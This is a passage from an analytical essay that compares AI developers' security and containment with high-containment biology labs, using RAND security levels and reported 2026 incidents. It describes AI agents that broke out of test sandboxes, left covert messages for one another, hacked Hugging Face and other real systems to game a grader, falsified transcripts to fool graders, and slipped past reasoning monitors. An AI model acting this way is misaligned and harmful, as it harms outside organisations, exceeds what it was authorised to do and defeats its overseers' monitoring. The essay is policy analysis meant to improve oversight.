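| SL2 | Opportunists, such as senders of ransomware or mass phishing emails |
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups and insiders |
| SL4 | The leading state hackers, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The leading state hackers, in their top-priority operations |

The speaker in the 2024 talk guessed that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after a breach at Anthropic in April 2026, puts the leading companies at about SL3, though some of their measures are closer to SL4. Anthropic, for example, allows only approved software to run and limits how fast data can leave its network, which slows anyone trying to copy very large files. Both assessments are one commentator's judgement, not audit results.

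There is less doubt about the top of the scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that even current best practice falls short of SL5. The standards are also new. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first revision of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* only in May.

If SL3 is about right, developers fall short of what Anthropic recommends for the industry. Its policy calls for security roughly at SL4 once AI dramatically accelerates AI research, although Anthropic does not promise to reach that level regardless of what its competitors do. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November 2026 stating that Anthropic has met this capability threshold. The company based that decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it has seen current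 models do.

Biology labs may be ahead of AI developers in guarding against their own staff. The FBI checks the background of everyone who works with select agents in a registered US laboratory. Anthropic decided in May 2025 that its main security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at the time was many people bypassing a model's safeguards.

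The third premise would be stronger if it were restated without the comparison, as the claim that AI developers' security is too weak for some of the attackers they are likely to face. The RAND scale and the assessments based on it support that claim reasonably well. This evidence doesn't depend on laboratory accidents, so biology adds little to this part of the argument.

### Deliberate theft and models that act

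Stealing model weights is a deliberate act, so biosecurity, which guards against theft and misuse, may be a closer match for AI security than biosafety, which guards mostly against mistakes. But there is little evidence about theft from biology labs, and the select agent programme's figures for 2024 include no thefts. The best-known deliberate release is the 2001 anthrax letters, which the FBI attributed to a US government scientist with authorised access. That case is a reason to worry about insiders, but it cannot be used to estimate how often they misuse their access.

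The theft of a file is also harder to notice than the theft of a vial. Registered laboratories keep inventories of their vials, and a count may reveal that one is missing, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place. An inventory can still miss a theft, since a thief could take a drop from a vial and grow more.

Human error still matters for AI. A setting chosen carelessly can expose secrets without any attacker, as happened at Anthropic in March 2026, and it can make deliberate theft easier. The general lesson that people make mistakes in routine work applies to AI developers, but the accident rates from biology labs do not.

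AI models also differ from pathogens in that a model may try to escape, whereas a virus cannot look for a gap in the ventilation or rewrite the laboratory's rules. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats models in internal use as possible insider threats that might try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. AI containment failures in 2026 showed that models can act outside the environments meant to confine them. The laboratory record probably makes this kind of failure look easier to prevent than it is, because laboratories have never had to contain anything that can plan.

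### Whether anyone can recall a leak

The fourth premise is strongest for model weights. Every copy works as well as the original, and whoever holds one can hide it or pass it on. The developer's safety training offers little protection. For a few hundred dollars, researchers at Palisade removed the safeguards from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released. Some escaped pathogens are easier to contain than copied weights, because the people carrying them can be isolated. Health authorities stopped the 2004 SARS outbreak in Beijing by isolating patients and their contacts.

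Unlike a virus, which copies itself in each person it infects, a large model needs expensive computers that a thief must own, rent or break into. This limits what a small group could do with a stolen model, and a cloud company that noticed the model could shut it down. It would hardly limit a large state, the kind of thief that developers are least able to stop. The damage may also shrink with time, because a stolen model gives little advantage once equally capable models are freely available.

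Research findings are harder to protect than weights because weights can stay on a few secure servers, while findings are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some are short enough to explain in a conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the RAND levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress and identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain them. The experts consulted for the paper considered human routes, such as informants and careless talk, highly feasible for attackers at every skill level.

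Basic protection against this is affordable, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many leading developers may already have it. The two highest levels of protection would change how researchers work. They could require shielded rooms, government-standard vetting, and limits on travel and communication. Some of these measures might be impossible without government help.

A leaked finding usually does less immediate harm than leaked weights, though. The recipient still needs computers, data and skilled staff to turn it into a model, and might have made the same discovery later. The developer mostly loses time, which can still be valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

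Many findings also spread openly, through publications or staff who change jobs. Fouchier announced his altered H5N1 virus at a conference, and physical containment could not have prevented that. Anyone who wants to keep a dangerous result from spreading has to decide early whether to do the research at all and, if so, who learns the result and whether to publish it.

### Rasmussen's reply

Some virologists object to the way outsiders describe their field. Rasmussen (2026), in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, retells the AI incidents of 2026 as a satire in which new viruses keep leaking from four competing laboratories. Bystanders ask for an investigation, then for outside oversight, and finally insist that the laboratories should not regulate themselves. Rasmussen, a virologist, points out that real virology is regulated at the institutional, local and federal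 levels, and sometimes internationally. She implies that AI companies have had similar failures without similar rules.

She is right about the main difference. A US laboratory needs permission before it may possess a select agent, and inspectors can arrive unannounced. AI developers face some regulation, but nothing so strict. The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reports that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose AI models. It also cites an estimate that the EU's AI Office has 145 staff, fewer than a quarter of whom work directly on regulation and compliance.

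Rasmussen overstates the limits on virologists when she writes that they "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks". Critics of Fouchier's research thought he was taking one, and most countries in the Global BioLabs scorecards received low scores for oversight of dual-use research. Anderson-Samways and Acharya note that US policies on newly engineered pathogens applied only to institutions with federal funding.

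Even so, her objection weakens the premises more than the conclusion. If laboratories are fairly safe because outsiders can inspect them and shut them down, their record is a poor argument that containment fails, but a better one for giving AI developers an outside regulator too.

### Protection beyond security

One way to depend less on security is to make the models safer, which Anthropic already does in part. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe of their own accord, citing limits on what they can do covertly, evidence about their behaviour, and mitigations that include weight security. A model that isn't inclined to escape is less dangerous if the barriers fail. The rough equivalent in biology is a weakened strain, but weakened strains can still kill, as the death of Malcolm Casadaban showed.

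Training a model to behave more safely does little against theft, since a thief can train that behaviour away. *Closing the AI Security Gap* adds that companies keep some models without safeguards for internal research, and a thief might take one of those. Never giving the model the dangerous ability is a more durable protection. Klotz similarly proposed studying flu without live airborne viruses. This approach is difficult because the same knowledge often has good uses, in both AI and virology.

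Developers can also limit what they build or release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security could keep pace. Such a pause reduces misuse by customers, but it does not protect against theft, because the weights of an unreleased model still exist on the company's servers. Only a limit on training would remove that risk. Anthropic's chief executive goes partway toward such a limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

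Outside oversight is the third possibility. Amodei's proposals include mandatory audits and independent evaluators working inside the companies. RAND has described four arrangements for overseeing AI security in particular:

- standards that the government enforces on developers of high-risk models
- government authorisation of developers for federal use
- an industry consortium that certifies its members
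- self-regulation with closer government support

These measures would mostly improve security itself. The kind of licensing Anderson-Samways and Acharya have in mind could go further, since a regulator could refuse a dangerous project before it began. They also suggest slowing or pausing AI development when nobody can assess the risk well enough.

Biology offers a direct precedent for restricting the work itself. In July 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services banned what it calls "dangerous gain-of-function research". Work that it considers only potentially dangerous now needs approval from an independent review body. The ban came 15 months after an executive order paused new federal funding for such research. The ban shows that a government was unwilling to rely on containment for the riskiest experiments, but it doesn't show that this judgement was correct. *Five Things* traces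 the order's political origins to the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, and criticises some of the policy's seven categories because they could cover routine microbiology.

The policy also exempts purely computational work to design new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" takes part. Researchers may therefore use a computer to design an organism they are forbidden to make. An AI rule with the same gap would restrict training a dangerous model but let anyone publish the methods for building it.

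## What AI developers' own containment failures add

In July 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their models had acted outside their test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. These incidents show that AI containment can fail, so the argument about AI developers no longer rests only on the analogy with biology labs. The biology record is still useful as a standard for judging how well developers notice and count such failures.

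### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, asks a model to exploit a known weakness in software and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". OpenAI switched off the safeguards that limit hacking by its public models so that it could see the tested models' full ability. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet connection. The models worked as agents, taking long series of actions without a person directing each one. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to customers, also took part.

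Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but those that got stuck found a way to leave messages in an internal service that supplied software packages. They then used a previously unknown flaw in the same service to reach the internet.

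METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on this message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote the report with a researcher from Redwood Research after six days at OpenAI's offices. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents or OpenAI's response, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

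The attack gained the agents nothing. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the flags, but they expected the grader to check how they had obtained them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the grader did not check how the agents obtained the flags.

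Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and took full control of at least one. They collected passwords and other credentials, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on other services whose login details were exposed online. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the company's AI-assisted monitoring had caught an attack by autonomous agents earlier that week. Hugging Face had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert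 about odd activity in its own systems led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the two events a day later, nine days after agents first broke into a Hugging Face server.

OpenAI had several chances to act sooner.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board or see its importance |
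| 27 June | An alert about agents probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of the package service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July; agents were back on the internet the next day |

The software flaw was new, so OpenAI could hardly have patched it in advance. The missed warnings are a more ordinary failure and more like the laboratory accidents. At Pirbright, too, people knew that part of the system was inadequate and did not follow up.

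OpenAI has since put riskier tests behind two separate layers of network controls and locked away the research model's weights. It paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It also extended its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. Staff who receive a severe alert should now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company had already tuned its monitoring to this kind of behaviour.

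### Anthropic's review and later disclosures

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations, starting in April. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left a connection open. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

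The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but carried on and accessed several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems downloaded and ran. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that it had missed in its first search. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because Claude seemed to believe everything it encountered was simulated. Anthropic now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the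 systems were real, the model usually still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended, which makes them failures of containment. But the model's good behaviour should have been a second barrier, and it also failed in most runs. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

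In August, OpenAI (2026) described a hacking exercise in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access. The institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond what it had authorised. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. OpenAI also reported that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test run by Irregular, again through a connection left open by mistake.

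Press reports describe further cases in less detail. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that Meta acknowledged its models also hacked real systems during testing. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents used the site as a message board and that OpenAI kept quiet about it for weeks. OpenAI has been less exact than Anthropic about totals. In a July update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) mentioned "a few accounts" that its models had accessed during other tests.

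### Stolen weights and leaked research

None of these accounts describes a theft of model weights. Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out in the three incidents it first reported, and OpenAI lists the losses at Hugging Face as credentials, code and data. The models stayed on their developers' computers and sent commands to outside systems, so the developers could stop them by shutting down the tests. That would not work against a thief who had a copy of the weights. The incidents support the claim that containment fails, but they do not show the irreversible loss described in the argument's fourth premise.

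In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of one of the company's early customers had leaked the weights of a version of an older Mistral model. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI computing systems. Both people had legitimate access to the material, so stronger outer defences would have made little difference.

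Unauthorised use of a model is a separate problem. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* relays a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that members of a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, partly through one member's job at an Anthropic contractor. People who use a model through a company's systems can misuse it, but they do not get its weights, and the company can cut them off.

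### Whether the models "escaped"

There is little sign in these incidents that the models wanted to get free, so the word "escape" can mislead. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. Anthropic wrote in July that Claude had not deliberately tried to escape and had gone through an open path. OpenAI stressed that its model's break-in during the Irregular test involved no "sophisticated sandbox escape". The word can also make people think that a copy of the model is now loose on the internet.

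The word "escape" is easiest to justify for the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had built barriers to keep its agents off the internet, and the agents broke through them. Some noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and went ahead, while others refused to take part. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's models had "escaped an isolated test environment". The word also doesn't imply intent in biology, where a virus can escape through a leaking pipe.

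In the biological sense of the word, Claude's use of an open connection could also count as an "escape". The word fits the UK exercise poorly because the organisers had opened the connection themselves. "Containment failure" is a safer term for the whole group because it doesn't specify how much the model was at fault.

### Detection, reporting and rates

The AI record is much shorter than the biological one, and both depend heavily on what institutions choose to look for and disclose.

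| | High-containment laboratories | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices | Laboratory staff, or doctors and farmers once people or animals fall ill | The victim, the tester's monitoring, or the developer in a later search |
| How long it takes | About a week for the CDC's 2014 anthrax incident; some infections never come to light | From three days or less in the UK exercise to about seven months for Anthropic's January incident |
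| Whether reporting is compulsory | In the United States, for select agents; in few other countries | Only for narrow classes of incident |
| What a rate could be based on | Registered institutions and approved workers, though the data are crude | No agreed count of sealed test runs |

AI developers have a clear advantage over biology labs because they can keep a full log of what a model did. Anthropic could search in August for an incident from January, whereas a lab cannot go back and review a needle stick that nobody noticed. But logs help only if somebody reads them, and a model may tamper with them. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, apparently to fool the grader. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

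Compulsory reporting is limited. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but loss of control over a model qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. None of the incidents above is known to have caused either. The public knows about Anthropic's cases because the company chose to search for them and publish the results. Under-reporting may therefore be as serious a problem as in biology, though nobody has measured it with an anonymous survey like the Belgian one.

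The missing denominator makes the totals hard to interpret. Anthropic first counted six runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The later count was seven among 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mostly because the wider search included huge numbers of transcripts unrelated to hacking. Neither figure is a failure rate for sealed tests, because the environments were not sealed.

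The number of runs matters because developers run so many. METR reports that the ExploitGym experiments alone launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each run had a one-in-a-million chance of a containment failure. Klotz's formula for escapes then gives the chance of at least one failure in a million independent runs:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

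With 10,000 runs the chance would be only about 1%. These results show only that a failure too rare to appear in a small trial can become likely over the number of runs that developers carry out. They are not estimates of the risk at any company, because nobody has measured the true rate.

The assumption that failures are independent is also less reasonable for AI developers than it was for laboratories. All four of Anthropic's incidents came from tests built by the same partner, and OpenAI's agents passed their discoveries to one another. One mistake can expose thousands of runs at once, so failures are likely to come in clusters.

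### Outside scrutiny

Outsiders have begun to check some of the developers' claims. For its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR received about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' unedited reasoning. It took no payment from OpenAI apart from free credits for experiments on the company's models. But the transcripts were so long that METR left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in.

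METR also agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents. Under the agreement, which Anthropic announced in September, the work was to last eight weeks unless the two sides extended it. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour, but that new monitors which review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated. Both of METR's investigations needed the company's consent, whereas the US regulator of dangerous pathogens can inspect a laboratory without the laboratory's consent.

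Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can also demand information from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself without the providers' consent. But Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing happens in real-world conditions. The Act may therefore not cover many of the pre-release tests in which these failures happened.
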